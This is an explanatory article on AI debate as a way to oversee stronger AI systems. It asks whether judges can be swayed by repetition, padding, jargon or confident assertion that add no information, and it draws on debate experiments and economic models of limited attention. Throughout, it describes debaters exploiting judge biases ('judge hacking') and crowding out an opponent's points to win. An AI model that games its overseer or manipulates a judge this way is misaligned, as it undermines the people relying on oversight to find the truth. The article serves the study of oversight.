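# Robustness of AI debate to persuasive arguments that add no information

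## How AI debate works and what counts as an uninformative argument

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner, and developers can use the verdict as a reward to train the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* because training on human ratings can fail when a task is too complicated for the rater to judge directly. In a debate, an opponent who gains from finding a flaw in an answer might point it out to the judge.

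AI debate depends on the debater who is right being more likely to win. A debater that repeats a point, or stretches a one-line observation to four paragraphs, gives the judge no new reason to believe it. If this still persuades the judge, training will reward it and produce more of it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for the general failure, in which AI systems learn to exploit the judge's biases. Repetition and padding are perhaps the most obvious examples.

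### The debate game

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge reads everything and decides who won, following an instruction in ordinary language such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

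"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument from the enormous tree of things the two could have discussed, and takes it as evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game. In this idealised picture, a debater with nothing left to add resigns rather than restating its case.

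The debates are mainly for training. Afterwards the model can answer without an opponent or a judge, so the debates shape its answers only through what the verdicts rewarded. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) calculates rewards directly from the judge's votes. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on rewards that another model gives.) The judge, a small language model that is not itself trained, votes eight times on whether a proposed solution to a mathematics problem is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. A rhetorical flourish that reliably changes one of the eight votes therefore adds 0.125 to a debater's reward in every debate.

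The method rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed it shows a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that there should then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob needs another lie. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own) both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They call the claim empirical and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others.

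They also support the method with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge restricted to fast (polynomial-time) computations can, on its own, confirm a proposed answer only if it comes with a proof that is quick to check. Such problems form the class NP. With two debaters playing optimally, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any competitive game of limited length. However, the theorem lets its user choose the judge, and the chosen judge applies an exact test to the finished debate, which emphasis cannot affect. The theorem therefore doesn't cover how a real judge responds to emphasis.

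Their one machine experiment also doesn't test persuasive arguments that add no information. Two agents argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, each revealing one true pixel per turn to a judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels in total, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9%; with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not rephrase it or surround it with confident prose.

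### Consultancy and the proposer-critic form

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and no opponent replies. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) set the standard form of consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. This is a worst-case stand-in for training on human ratings, which may teach a model merely to sound truthful. With human debaters and questions about stories the judges had not read, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In newer experiments by Carro and colleagues, with AI debaters and human judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but changed little with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

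In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that consultancy is easy to beat in their comparison because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. They also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses, to measure how much a protocol would amplify the AI's existing mistakes.

Much recent work uses an asymmetric version of debate, the proposer-critic form. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a proposer that works out a solution and argues for it, a critic that agrees or disagrees, and a judge that decides only whether the proposer's solution is correct. The solver and opponent in the training experiment with eight votes have roughly these roles, except that the opponent is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution.

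### What makes an argument uninformative

Let θ stand for the answer to the question, h for the transcript so far together with anything else the judge can see, and m for a debater's next message. The message adds nothing about the answer if

P(θ | h, m) = P(θ | h)

for a reader who has fully processed h, meaning someone who has read all of it, remembers it and grasps what follows from it. After reading m, this reader believes exactly what they believed before. An uninformative argument is a message of that kind.

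Under this definition, whether an argument is informative depends on what is already in the transcript, so a sentence that was informative the first time can add nothing when repeated. It also depends on what the reader already knows. For example, most travellers would learn something from the statement that a passport takes six weeks to arrive, but a passport clerk would not.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, make the definition measurable, at least in principle, by computing the conditional mutual information I(m; ω | H) for each message. This is the average amount that the message reveals about the true state of the world ω to someone who already has the history H. It equals zero exactly when the equation above holds for every message the speaker might send. They take low values to suggest that a speaker is deliberately withholding information,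 but in a debate a low value is equally consistent with a speaker who has nothing left to add. Calculating it requires a model of how a debater's words depend on the truth, which is easier to get in a constructed game than in free prose.

Suppose a watch has vanished from a country house. One debater accuses the gardener, and the other accuses the cook. The first debater has already told the judge about a muddy boot print under the window. In its next turn, it could send several kinds of message that give the judge no new information.

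- Verbatim repetition: it mentions the boot print again in the same words.
- Paraphrase: it observes that somebody left soil from the flower beds beneath the sill. This is harder to catch, because a judge reading quickly may count a second clue.
- Padding: it sets the boot print inside a page about the house, the weather and the duties of a fair-minded judge.
- Emphasis: it calls the print decisive, or moves it to the top of the speech.
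- Jargon: it reports a footwear impression with adherent horticultural substrate.
- Confident assertion: it declares that the gardener's guilt is beyond doubt.

Several of these have counterparts in the psychology of judgment. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) defines verbosity bias as favouring longer responses whether or not the extra content improves the answer, and pro-jargon bias as taking technical language as a sign of rigour or expertise even when it adds no substance. It also studies anchoring, the influence of whatever the judge hears first. The debaters trigger anchoring by changing where an already introduced fact appears in the argument, which is a form of emphasis in the sense used here. The fourth device is the logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two options. A fallacy is uninformative to a reader who sees that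 the conclusion does not follow, but it exploits a different weakness, because the judge has to miss a bad inference rather than just overrate a fact.

Confident assertion is the least clear-cut item on the list. An expert's certainty is often good evidence, because experts tend to be certain when they are right. But a debater assigned to accuse the gardener will sound certain whether or not the gardener is guilty, so a judge who knows about the assignment should give the tone no weight.

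### The fully attentive Bayesian judge

How an ideal judge would treat such messages is a matter of arithmetic. A Bayesian judge revises beliefs by the rules of probability, and for two rival answers the rule is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × P(m | θ₁, h) / P(m | θ₂, h)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the message is if the first answer is true than if the second is. Suppose the judge starts at even odds between the gardener and the cook, and the boot print is three times as probable if the gardener did it. The odds become 3 to 1, so the judge's belief that the gardener is guilty rises to 75%. Now suppose the debater repeats the boot print argument in different words, and would have done so whoever took the watch. The repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the belief stays at 75% however many times the debater repeats it. A separate clue of the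 same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. A judge who mistook the repetition for a separate clue would also reach 90%, which is fifteen points higher than the evidence justifies.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, derive a broader limit on how any speaker can influence such a judge. A speaker can move the judge's belief up or down, but the judge's later belief, averaged over everything the judge might hear, must equal the earlier one.

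This protects the judge less than it seems to, as their own example shows. A prosecutor faces a judge who thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the result honestly. The judge would acquit everyone after an investigation that reveals nothing, and would convict 30% of defendants after one that reveals everything. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt in 60% of cases (the 30% who are guilty, plus three sevenths of the 70% who are innocent). In those cases the judge believes the chance of guilt is 50%, just enough to convict, and in the other 40% the judge believes it is zero. The judge's average belief is still 30%,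 as it must be (60% × 50% + 40% × 0). But the judge now convicts 60% of defendants, where an investigation that reveals nothing would have led to no convictions, and half of the people convicted are innocent. The judge is right in 70% of cases, the same as if every defendant were acquitted.

Selective evidence can therefore steer a fully rational judge, but arguments that carry no information cannot. In the example, an uninformative investigation wins the prosecutor no convictions. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion in this literature as influencing behaviour by providing information, which excludes persuasion without it. If padding or repetition changes verdicts, some assumption behind the ideal judge has failed. The obvious candidate is unlimited attention, since reading, remembering and checking arguments takes real judges effort. Economists have built models of rational judges with this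 limit.

The averaging rule holds from the judge's own point of view, but a debater with different beliefs may expect the judge's belief to shift on average. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that, under certain ordering conditions, when two people start from different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's average estimate closer to their own. In the prosecutor example, somebody who knows that the defendant is guilty can be sure that the judge's belief in guilt will rise from 30% to 50%, while somebody who knows that the defendant is innocent expects it to fall to about 21% on average. Real information therefore favours the side that is right, on average, even when an interested party has designed it, which is a point in favour of debate. An empty message gives that side no such advantage, because it leaves an ideal judge's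 belief unchanged whichever debater sends it.

### Where the definition strains

An argument can help actual judges a great deal without adding evidence, because they, unlike the ideal reader, have not drawn every conclusion that the transcript supports. Alice's remark about the passport might be an example, since the judge may have already known about the delay but not connected it with Bali. A mathematical proof is the extreme case, since everything in it follows from axioms that the reader already accepts.

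There is good evidence that a critic can help a judge without supplying new facts. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic has no hidden facts to reveal, but it can name an input on which a computer program fails and leave the judge to check. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge tended to report what the critic said instead of checking it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could quote from an article the judge had not seen, but had little or no advantage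 when the judge and debaters had the same material. Pointing out what follows from shared evidence seems to help less reliably than supplying new evidence, but it would be a mistake to class it as padding.

One can separate the two by asking what the ideal reader would believe. Suppose a distracted judge barely noticed the boot print and stands at 60%. A reminder that takes the judge to 75% corrects an error, but the same reminder does damage if it carries the judge on to 85%. On this view, a message is harmful when it moves the judge away from the belief that the transcript warrants. Literal repetition can therefore help or harm, depending on how well the judge was reading.

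A debater's choice to repeat a point can also be informative, because a judge may wonder why the debater didn't use the turn for something better. Similarly, in the photograph game, each debater may reveal one pixel during the whole debate, so if Alice misstates a pixel's colour, Bob can expose her by revealing it. Irving and colleagues conclude that if Bob doesn't reveal it, he is admitting that Alice is telling the truth.

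To see how strong the effect could be, suppose that debaters at this stage run out of new points and repeat an old one 20% of the time when defending the truth and 60% of the time when defending a falsehood. A repetition is then a third as likely if the debater's claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The judge who was at 75% for the gardener would drop to 50% on hearing about the boot print again. Strictly, then, a repetition is uninformative only if debaters would repeat themselves equally often whether they were defending the truth or a falsehood.

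Whether a judge could use this in practice depends on the rules of the debate. Liu and colleagues forbid new evidence in the closing speeches, so both debaters have to return to old material and the judge can infer little from it. A judge could also learn something from how long each debater takes to write. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often take longer, so they withheld each pair of speeches from the judge until both were in.

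### Arguments too long for anyone to check

Debate also faces the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which an argument may contain plenty of information, or a fatal error, in a form the judge cannot verify. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never met, and a debate of a hundred statements of which a person can hold only three in mind at once. Reading such material would change an ideal reader's belief a good deal, but nobody can tell the judge, in a form the judge can check, which way it should change. By contrast, the judge can detect an empty argument by comparing it with the transcript. Designers have therefore proposed special protocols for uncheckable arguments, but these do not automatically help against a debater who repeats the same point. Enough repetition can also make an easy debate hard to follow, by pushing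 the decisive statement out of the three the judge has in mind.

### Measuring robustness

A debate protocol is robust to a device, such as padding, if using the device does not move verdicts toward the side that uses it. Experimenters have to test the device on each side, because padding might lower accuracy if only the wrong side used it, but might raise accuracy and look like an improvement if only the correct side did.

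Liu and colleagues do so with debates about detective stories that have a known culprit. For each story they produced one plain debate, and then versions in which either the debater accusing the culprit or the debater accusing an innocent suspect used a given device. The opponent's speeches stayed word for word the same. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the guilty party. The analysis labels the two debaters A and B and sets X to +1 if A uses the device, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. It then fits a logistic model in which the log-odds of choosing A are α + βX. The effect of the device, in points of probability, is

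Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. In words, Δ is half the difference between how often A wins when A uses the device and how often A wins when B uses it. For a fully attentive Bayesian judge and a truly empty device, Δ is zero. Across all four of their devices together, Liu and colleagues estimate 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If the two sides would otherwise have been level, that corresponds to winning 58.6% of the time with the device and 41.4% against it, as if it were a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

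Let c be the rise in the correct side's win rate when that side uses the device, and w the rise in the wrong side's win rate when the wrong side does. The average of c and w shows how susceptible the judge is. If each side uses the device in half of the debates, overall accuracy changes by (c − w)/2, which is zero when c and w are equal. A judge may therefore be highly susceptible to padding and show no loss of accuracy in a balanced test, even though its verdicts would still reward debaters for padding during training. Carro and colleagues apply a similar two-sided approach to judges' initial beliefs. They arrange for about half of their judges to begin with a correct general belief and half with a mistaken one, then count how many the debate corrects and how many it misleads.

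The 8.6 points do not cleanly measure the effect of empty argument as defined above. The wordy version of each speech included an additional supporting reason, so some of its effect may be legitimate. Liu and colleagues also kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of six AI models changed its verdict toward the side with the device and none changed away from it, which selects for manipulations that work. Isolating the effect of length would require pairs of speeches that contain the same reasons but differ in length, without this screening.

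## Why repetition can move a rational judge with limited attention

Repetition does not sway an ideal judge, but economic models of people with limited attention, usually shoppers or voters, suggest four ways a message that adds nothing to the transcript can still change a sensible judge's verdict. The judge may have missed the point the first time. It may find learning effortful and rely on its first impression. Padding may use up attention the judge needed for the opponent's reply. Or the judge may treat the resources spent on sending a message as evidence. None of these requires the judge to count the same clue twice, which is a separate error with its own models.

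### Missed messages

Suppose the judge notices each mention of a point with probability q, whether or not it noticed the others. After n mentions, the chance that it has noticed the point at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.5, the chance that the judge has taken in the boot print is 50% after one mention, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. A judge that first takes it in on the third mention is right to move from even odds to 3 to 1, because the evidence is new to the judge even though it was already in the transcript.

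If a judge notices a point with probability q each time it appears, a second mention raises the chance of noticing it by q(1 − q). This gain is largest for judges that catch about half of what they read and zero for those that catch everything. Repetition should have no effect on a judge that already knows the point. An experimenter could test this by asking judges to list the debaters' points before one is repeated, then checking whether only the judges who had left out that point change their minds.

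A judge can also choose how closely to read. Dall'Ara (2025) models this choice in *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver*. The receiver knows what kind of evidence is available and picks an effort level, which is the probability of seeing what the evidence shows. The receiver prefers less effort, all else equal, so it exerts more when the evidence is more useful for its decision.

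Repetition has less effect when the judge can choose how carefully to read, because a judge that expects to hear a point three times can read each mention less carefully. Suppose the effort of reading a passage rises with the square of q, and a judge that expects a single mention chooses q = 0.5. If it knows that three mentions are coming, it does best to lower q to about 0.27 for each. It then notices the point 61% of the time, instead of the 87.5% it would reach by keeping q at 0.5.

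Persistence can also work for a different reason. *Receiver Inattention and Persuading to Be Persuaded* (Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which a founder pitches to an investor who thinks the business has a 50% chance of success and will fund it at 60%. The most persuasive pitch is too complex for the investor's limited attention. The best remaining pitch succeeds half the time, but if it fails, the investor's belief drops to 20%, too low for another pitch to succeed. A gentler opening pitch succeeds only 40% of the time but leaves the belief at a third when it fails. A follow-up can then still work, which brings the overall success rate to 64%. Each pitch gives the investor new evidence that even an ideal reader would learn from, though the founder may look repetitive from outside.

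### Costly learning

Rational inattention is a family of models in which a decision-maker chooses how much to learn and pays for it. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, work out what happens when someone has to pick one of several options and can ask any questions about them first. Each unit of uncertainty removed costs λ. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which makes the total cost proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the decision-maker expects to need. The best strategy then leads to this choice rule:

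P_i = P_i⁰ exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P_j⁰ exp(v_j/λ)

Here v_i is the true payoff from picking option i, and P_i is the probability of picking it given the true payoffs. P_i⁰ is the decision-maker's leaning, meaning the probability of picking option i averaged over every situation it considers possible. With two answers, the rule looks much like Bayes' rule in odds:

P₁/P₂ = (P₁⁰/P₂⁰) × exp((v₁ − v₂)/λ)

Only the last factor depends on the truth. As λ rises, that factor shrinks towards 1, so the leaning has more influence on the outcome. The leaning also becomes more lopsided, because a judge that learns less goes with its initial favourite more often.

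Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the judge starts out 70% confident that the gardener took the watch, but the cook did. If learning takes no effort (λ = 0), the judge always names the cook. At λ = 0.5 it names the cook 70% of the time, and at λ = 1 only 16% of the time. Above roughly λ = 1.2 it never does, because the effort of investigating outweighs the expected gain. Doubling the value of a correct verdict has the same effect as halving λ.

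The same arithmetic gives a point at which the judge stops looking. With two answers, it learns nothing more once its confidence exceeds

e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

which is about 73% at λ = 1. The boot print takes a judge from 50% to 75%. A judge that hears about it first will therefore find nothing else in the debate worth reading, so a debater can win with an early point of moderate strength even if the opponent has a better one.

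The formula contains no term for how often a debater makes a point, so repetition can matter only indirectly, for instance by making one side's evidence easier to find. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive person ignores duplicates, but the duplicates are options rather than arguments. In their example, a commuter choosing between a train and a bus should not become more likely to take a bus just because the company paints a second one a different colour. The result also depends on the commuter knowing in advance that the two buses are equivalent. A judge that hasn't recognised a paraphrase doesn't know that the two arguments are equivalent.

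The exponential form comes from the entropy cost. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that other information cost functions produce other choice rules, so the percentages above are only illustrative.

### Speakers who know that the judge is inattentive

A speaker who understands the limits of the judge's attention will take them into account. Bloedel and Segal (2019) study this in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, where a sender chooses what to reveal and a receiver must exert effort to process it. When their interests conflict, the effort required helps the receiver in one way and hurts it in another.

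The effort of reading helps the judge because the sender has to make the message worth reading. In the prosecutor example, the judge is right 70% of the time whether it follows the investigation or acquits everybody, so a judge that finds reading even slightly tiring would skip the report and acquit. Suppose the judge will read the report only if doing so raises its accuracy by at least five points, to 75%. The prosecutor then has to cut the share of all defendants who are wrongly convicted from 30% to 25%, which lowers total convictions from 60% to 55%. In a later version of their work, *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Bloedel and Segal (2021) report that disclosure tends to be more informative when attention takes more effort. Dall'Ara finds something similar when comparing attention that takes a little effort with attention that takes none.

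A sender whose interests conflict with the receiver's may harm the receiver by giving detailed information about exactly those situations where the two would want different decisions. The receiver takes in the detail imperfectly and makes mistakes, some of which benefit the sender. A debater could do this using only accurate statements.

Whether pure padding works in the same way depends on what the judge pays for. Write S for the truth, X for the message and M for what the receiver perceives. Bloedel and Segal make the cost of attention proportional to the mutual information between message and perception, which splits into two parts:

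I(X; M) = I(S; M) + I(X; M | S)

The term I(S; M) measures how much the receiver learns about the truth, and I(X; M | S) measures how much it learns about noise in the message. Under this measure of attention, a receiver uses attention only on what it perceives. It can ignore a paragraph about the weather without using any attention, so the paragraph has no effect. Bloedel and Segal prove a lemma that, in their main model, replacing any message with the estimate of the truth it supports does not change the outcome.

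That is a strong assumption about readers, because a person usually has to begin a paragraph to find out that it is safe to skip, and many AI judges process every word. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, a plain-language summary of the work, Bloedel explains that with other kinds of attention cost, a sender can gain by simplifying or complicating the "language" of a message without changing its information, such as when a retailer changes only the colour or font of a product description. The case for worrying about padding therefore depends on whether skipping it takes effort, which it probably does for most judges.

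A speaker who doesn't want to mislead may still do well to leave out some information. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a principal who wants an agent to decide well but does not bear the agent's effort of thinking. Full information is guaranteed to be the best policy only when there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, the agent may study one that matters less, and withholding information about it can redirect the agent's attention to the others.

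*Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same three economists, gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which each statement is true, false or uncertain. If paying attention is fairly easy for the student, the teacher should present some of the clearly true or false statements as uncertain. If it is harder, the teacher should exaggerate by presenting uncertain statements as leaning one way. The student learns less than the teacher could have taught but scores better because of the extra attention.

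Lipnowski and colleagues, like Bloedel and Segal, find that a well-meaning speaker should reveal everything when there are only two possible states of the world. This is mildly reassuring for debate, because a dispute over two answers with nothing else to learn fits that description. But most disputes also involve subsidiary questions, such as whether a witness is reliable, and an honest debater may then have to choose which true things to leave unsaid. Lipnowski and colleagues cite related work on courts, with examples in which a judge reduces the jury's sentencing errors by excluding some evidence.

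The two models also differ in what requires attention. Bloedel and Segal's receiver needs it to decipher a message, much like a judge working through a long speech. In the model of Lipnowski and colleagues, the agent needs it to learn about the world from available data, which is closer to a judge who checks a proposed program by running it. Padding should therefore be a bigger problem for a judge who has to read the argument than for one who can test the answer.

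### Crowding out

Padding can also make the judge less likely to read the opponent's arguments closely. Suppose the judge can closely read only K of the transcript's N passages and cannot tell beforehand which ones matter. It then reads any given passage closely with probability K/N. If K is 4 and N is 8, the judge has a 50% chance of closely reading the opponent's decisive reply. Adding eight passages of padding lowers that chance to 25%.

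If repetition works only because the judge overlooked a point, a debater has to restate that point to benefit. If it works by crowding out other points, a page about the history of the house will help just as much, and the benefit should disappear when the judge has plenty of time or knows where to look.

*Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) models sellers competing for a consumer's attention. The consumer divides a fixed amount of attention among several possible purchases, each promoted by a different seller. The chance of learning whether a purchase is worthwhile depends on both the seller's effort to explain it and the consumer's attention. A seller that explains its offer well therefore draws attention away from its rivals. Beforehand, sellers can send cues about which offers deserve a closer look. As cues become easier to send, the consumer at first benefits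 from the wider choice. Then sellers with worse offers join in, and eventually the consumer stops reading cues and chooses at random which offers to examine.

Persson then considers a single seller that the law requires to disclose unfavourable facts. The seller complies, but surrounds those facts with irrelevant ones until the consumer is unlikely to find them. Persson shows that if the disclosure must also be easy to understand, the seller can respond by changing the product, dividing its total value among so many components that nothing the consumer has time to learn could change the decision. A debater could similarly break one claim into forty steps, each clear but none important enough to settle the matter.

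The analogy with debate is imperfect, because the sellers in Persson's model promote different purchases and each ignores its effect on the others. In a zero-sum debate, a debater benefits directly from keeping the judge from noticing the opponent's point, so debaters have, if anything, a stronger motive to crowd out each other's arguments.

### Costly signals

Some advertisements state no facts about the product at all. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that they could still inform customers, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts later built a formal model of the idea. Suppose a campaign costs c. The customers it attracts are worth G to a firm with a good product, because they come back, and only B to a firm with a bad one. If

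B < c < G

then only firms with good products advertise, and customers can infer quality from the expense. If c falls below B, every firm advertises and the campaign has a likelihood ratio of 1.

In debate, c is the effort needed to produce another paragraph. This effort might be noticeable for a person writing by hand, but it is close to zero for an AI system. Either side can therefore produce as much text as the rules allow, so the judge can't infer from length who is right.

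Penalizing length would not fix this by itself. The seller of a bad product earns less from each customer because customers find out and leave, whereas a debater receives the same reward for winning whether or not it was right. Because B equals G, any penalty that deters one side also deters the other. A penalty would separate them only if being heard were worth more to the honest debater. That might be the case if a longer speech gave the opponent more chances to catch a lie, but then length would be informative because of the opponent's scrutiny.

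Finding a good argument may be hard even when writing it down takes no effort. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, Wojtowicz (2024) considers a speaker who wants to select facts from a stock so that a listener's belief rises above some level. The listener can quickly check whether a given selection does this, but finding one is NP-hard because each added fact can change what the others imply, so no known method is fast in every case. A short argument that fits the evidence unusually well might therefore be a sign of long search. However, a debater can search just as hard for a misleading selection as for a fair one, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is easy in some settings.

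Of the four channels, costly signalling looks the least relevant to AI debate, because it depends on text being hard to produce. The other three do not, and crowding out gets worse when text is easy to produce.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the honest debater has one point with a likelihood ratio of 4 in its favour, and the dishonest debater has one with a ratio of 2. The judge starts at even odds, notices each mention of a point with probability 0.5, and picks the answer it finds more likely. If it notices both points, the odds favour the honest debater 4 to 2. If it notices only one, it picks the debater who made it, and if it notices neither, it tosses a coin. For now, the judge infers nothing from points it might have missed.

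Write a for the probability that the judge notices the honest point and b for the probability that it notices the dishonest one. It picks the honest side with probability

a + ½(1 − a)(1 − b)

If each debater makes its point once, a and b are both 0.5 and the honest side wins 62.5% of the time. If the dishonest debater makes its point three times, b rises to 0.875 and the honest side's win rate falls to 53.1%. If both make their points three times, the honest side wins 88.3% of the time, because the judge nearly always notices the better point.

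Repetition is harmful or very useful, depending on who does it. Each debater gains by repeating itself, whatever the other does, so we should expect training to push both towards repetition. In this version of the example, that improves accuracy.

### When the judge considers what it missed

A judge that has noticed only one debater's point might reasonably wonder what the other debater said. Its conclusion should depend on what it knows about debates.

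Suppose first that a judge knows one debater has a point of strength 4 and the other a point of strength 2, but not which debater has which. If the judge notices only the weaker point, it can infer that the other debater has the stronger one and pick that debater. It picks the wrong debater only when it notices neither point, chooses at random and guesses wrong. The dishonest debater, who has the weaker point, hurts its own case by repeating it, because the judge becomes more likely to notice how weak the point is.

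Real judges seldom know so much. Suppose instead that the judge knows only how debates usually go. Debaters defending the truth have a strong point (ratio 4) in 40% of debates, a weak point (ratio 2) in another 40% and nothing useful in the remaining 20%. For debaters defending a falsehood, the figures are 10%, 20% and 70%. If a debater speaks once and the judge notices no useful point, the judge should count this mildly against the debater. The probability of noticing nothing is 60% if the debater is right and 85% if it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 0.71. If the judge has still noticed nothing after three turns, the ratio is 0.41, because the judge would probably have noticed a useful point by then if the debater had one.

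The table gives the honest side's chance of winning in the original example with each kind of judge.

| Mentions | Infers nothing from missed points | Knows the strengths of the two points | Knows how debates usually go |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 62.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Honest one, dishonest three | 53.1% | 96.9% | 56.3% |
| Three each | 88.3% | 99.2% | 88.3% |

General knowledge helps only a little here. If the judge notices nothing from either side, it now suspects the debater who had three chances. But if it notices only the dishonest point, it counts the honest debater's apparent silence against them and is 74% confident in the wrong answer instead of 67%.

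The example is an unlucky case for this judge, because the honest debater did have a strong point. The judge's reasoning is more useful over all debates with these frequencies. It is right 63.0% of the time when each debater speaks once. If only the wrong side takes three turns, and the judge has no reason to connect extra turns with being wrong, its accuracy rises to 79.9%, mainly because most debaters on the wrong side have no strong point and three turns make this apparent. In the same debates, accuracy falls from 63.0% to 57.8% for the judge who infers nothing from missed points.

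More generally, as long as q stays fixed and the judge draws the right inferences, extra mentions cannot lower its average accuracy, because it could always ignore them. An individual debater may still gain from repetition. In the example, the dishonest debater wins 43.8% of the time against this judge if it repeats its weak point and 37.5% if it speaks once.

In a preliminary paper, *Cognition, Argumentation, and Informed Choice*, Hafer and Landa (2018) model listeners who do and don't reason in this way. A Bayesian listener who finds an argument unpersuasive moves away from the speaker's position, while a "Watsonian" listener does not change their view. The name comes from the Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes draws a conclusion from a dog that did not bark and Dr Watson sees no significance in it. An earlier experiment by Hafer, Landa and Dickson found that a substantial share of people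 behave like Watson.

This affects what speakers are willing to say. A lone speaker facing a Bayesian audience does better to keep quiet, because the argument will probably fail and drive listeners away. With four possible positions, Hafer and Landa's formula implies that the speaker talks only if less than about 43% of the audience is Bayesian. Watsonians hear more arguments, although they make worse use of each one. By the same logic, a judge who penalised debaters for every weak point might discourage them from making useful ones.

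Unlike a skimming judge, Hafer and Landa's listeners know that they have heard the argument in full. A skimming judge can't be sure whether a debater who seemed silent had no argument or made one that the judge missed, so it should hold the apparent silence less strongly against the debater. In the example with general knowledge, the ratio would be 0.29 if the judge were certain that the debater had nothing to say, compared with 0.71 after one apparently silent turn in which the judge may have missed an argument.

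### What an opponent adds

If debaters can withhold facts but cannot fake them, an opponent who wants the other verdict will supply what the first speaker leaves out, because any fact that would change the judge's mind helps one of the two. Milgrom and Roberts showed in "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (1986) that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a judge with little sophistication or prior knowledge can reach a well-informed decision. With a single speaker, the judge would have to be suspicious enough to ask why a fact was missing.

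Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica later asked whether competition also helps when speakers design the evidence themselves, as the prosecutor does. According to Persson's summary of their 2017 work, competition may increase or decrease the information speakers reveal, but under certain conditions adding speakers cannot reduce it.

The prosecutor example shows why directly opposed interests help. Suppose the defendant has a lawyer who can also order investigations. The judge convicts if guilt seems at least 50% likely and acquits otherwise. If the judge would currently convict, the defence gains from a further investigation that might clear the defendant, and if the judge would acquit, the prosecutor gains from looking further. One side therefore wants to investigate as long as any doubt remains, so the process continues until the judge knows the truth and convicts only the guilty.

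An opponent may also make speakers more willing to offer arguments. In Hafer and Landa's model with four positions, if half the audience is Bayesian, a speaker who would otherwise keep quiet will speak when someone at the opposite position is also speaking. Both will speak as long as no more than 60% of listeners are Bayesian.

Even if the judge reads everything, extra experts may not help. Persson cites a model by Kartik and co-authors in which they can leave the decision-maker worse off, because each expert has less reason to gather costly information when others are gathering it.

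For AI debate, the more serious assumption is that the judge takes in whatever the debaters reveal. The lawyer's investigation doesn't help if the result is on page 300 and the judge stops reading at page 20. In the worked example, attention was effectively unlimited, because the judge noticed half of all mentions however many there were. Suppose instead that the judge notices one passage on average, however long the debate is. If there are N passages, the chance of noticing any given one is then q = 1/N.

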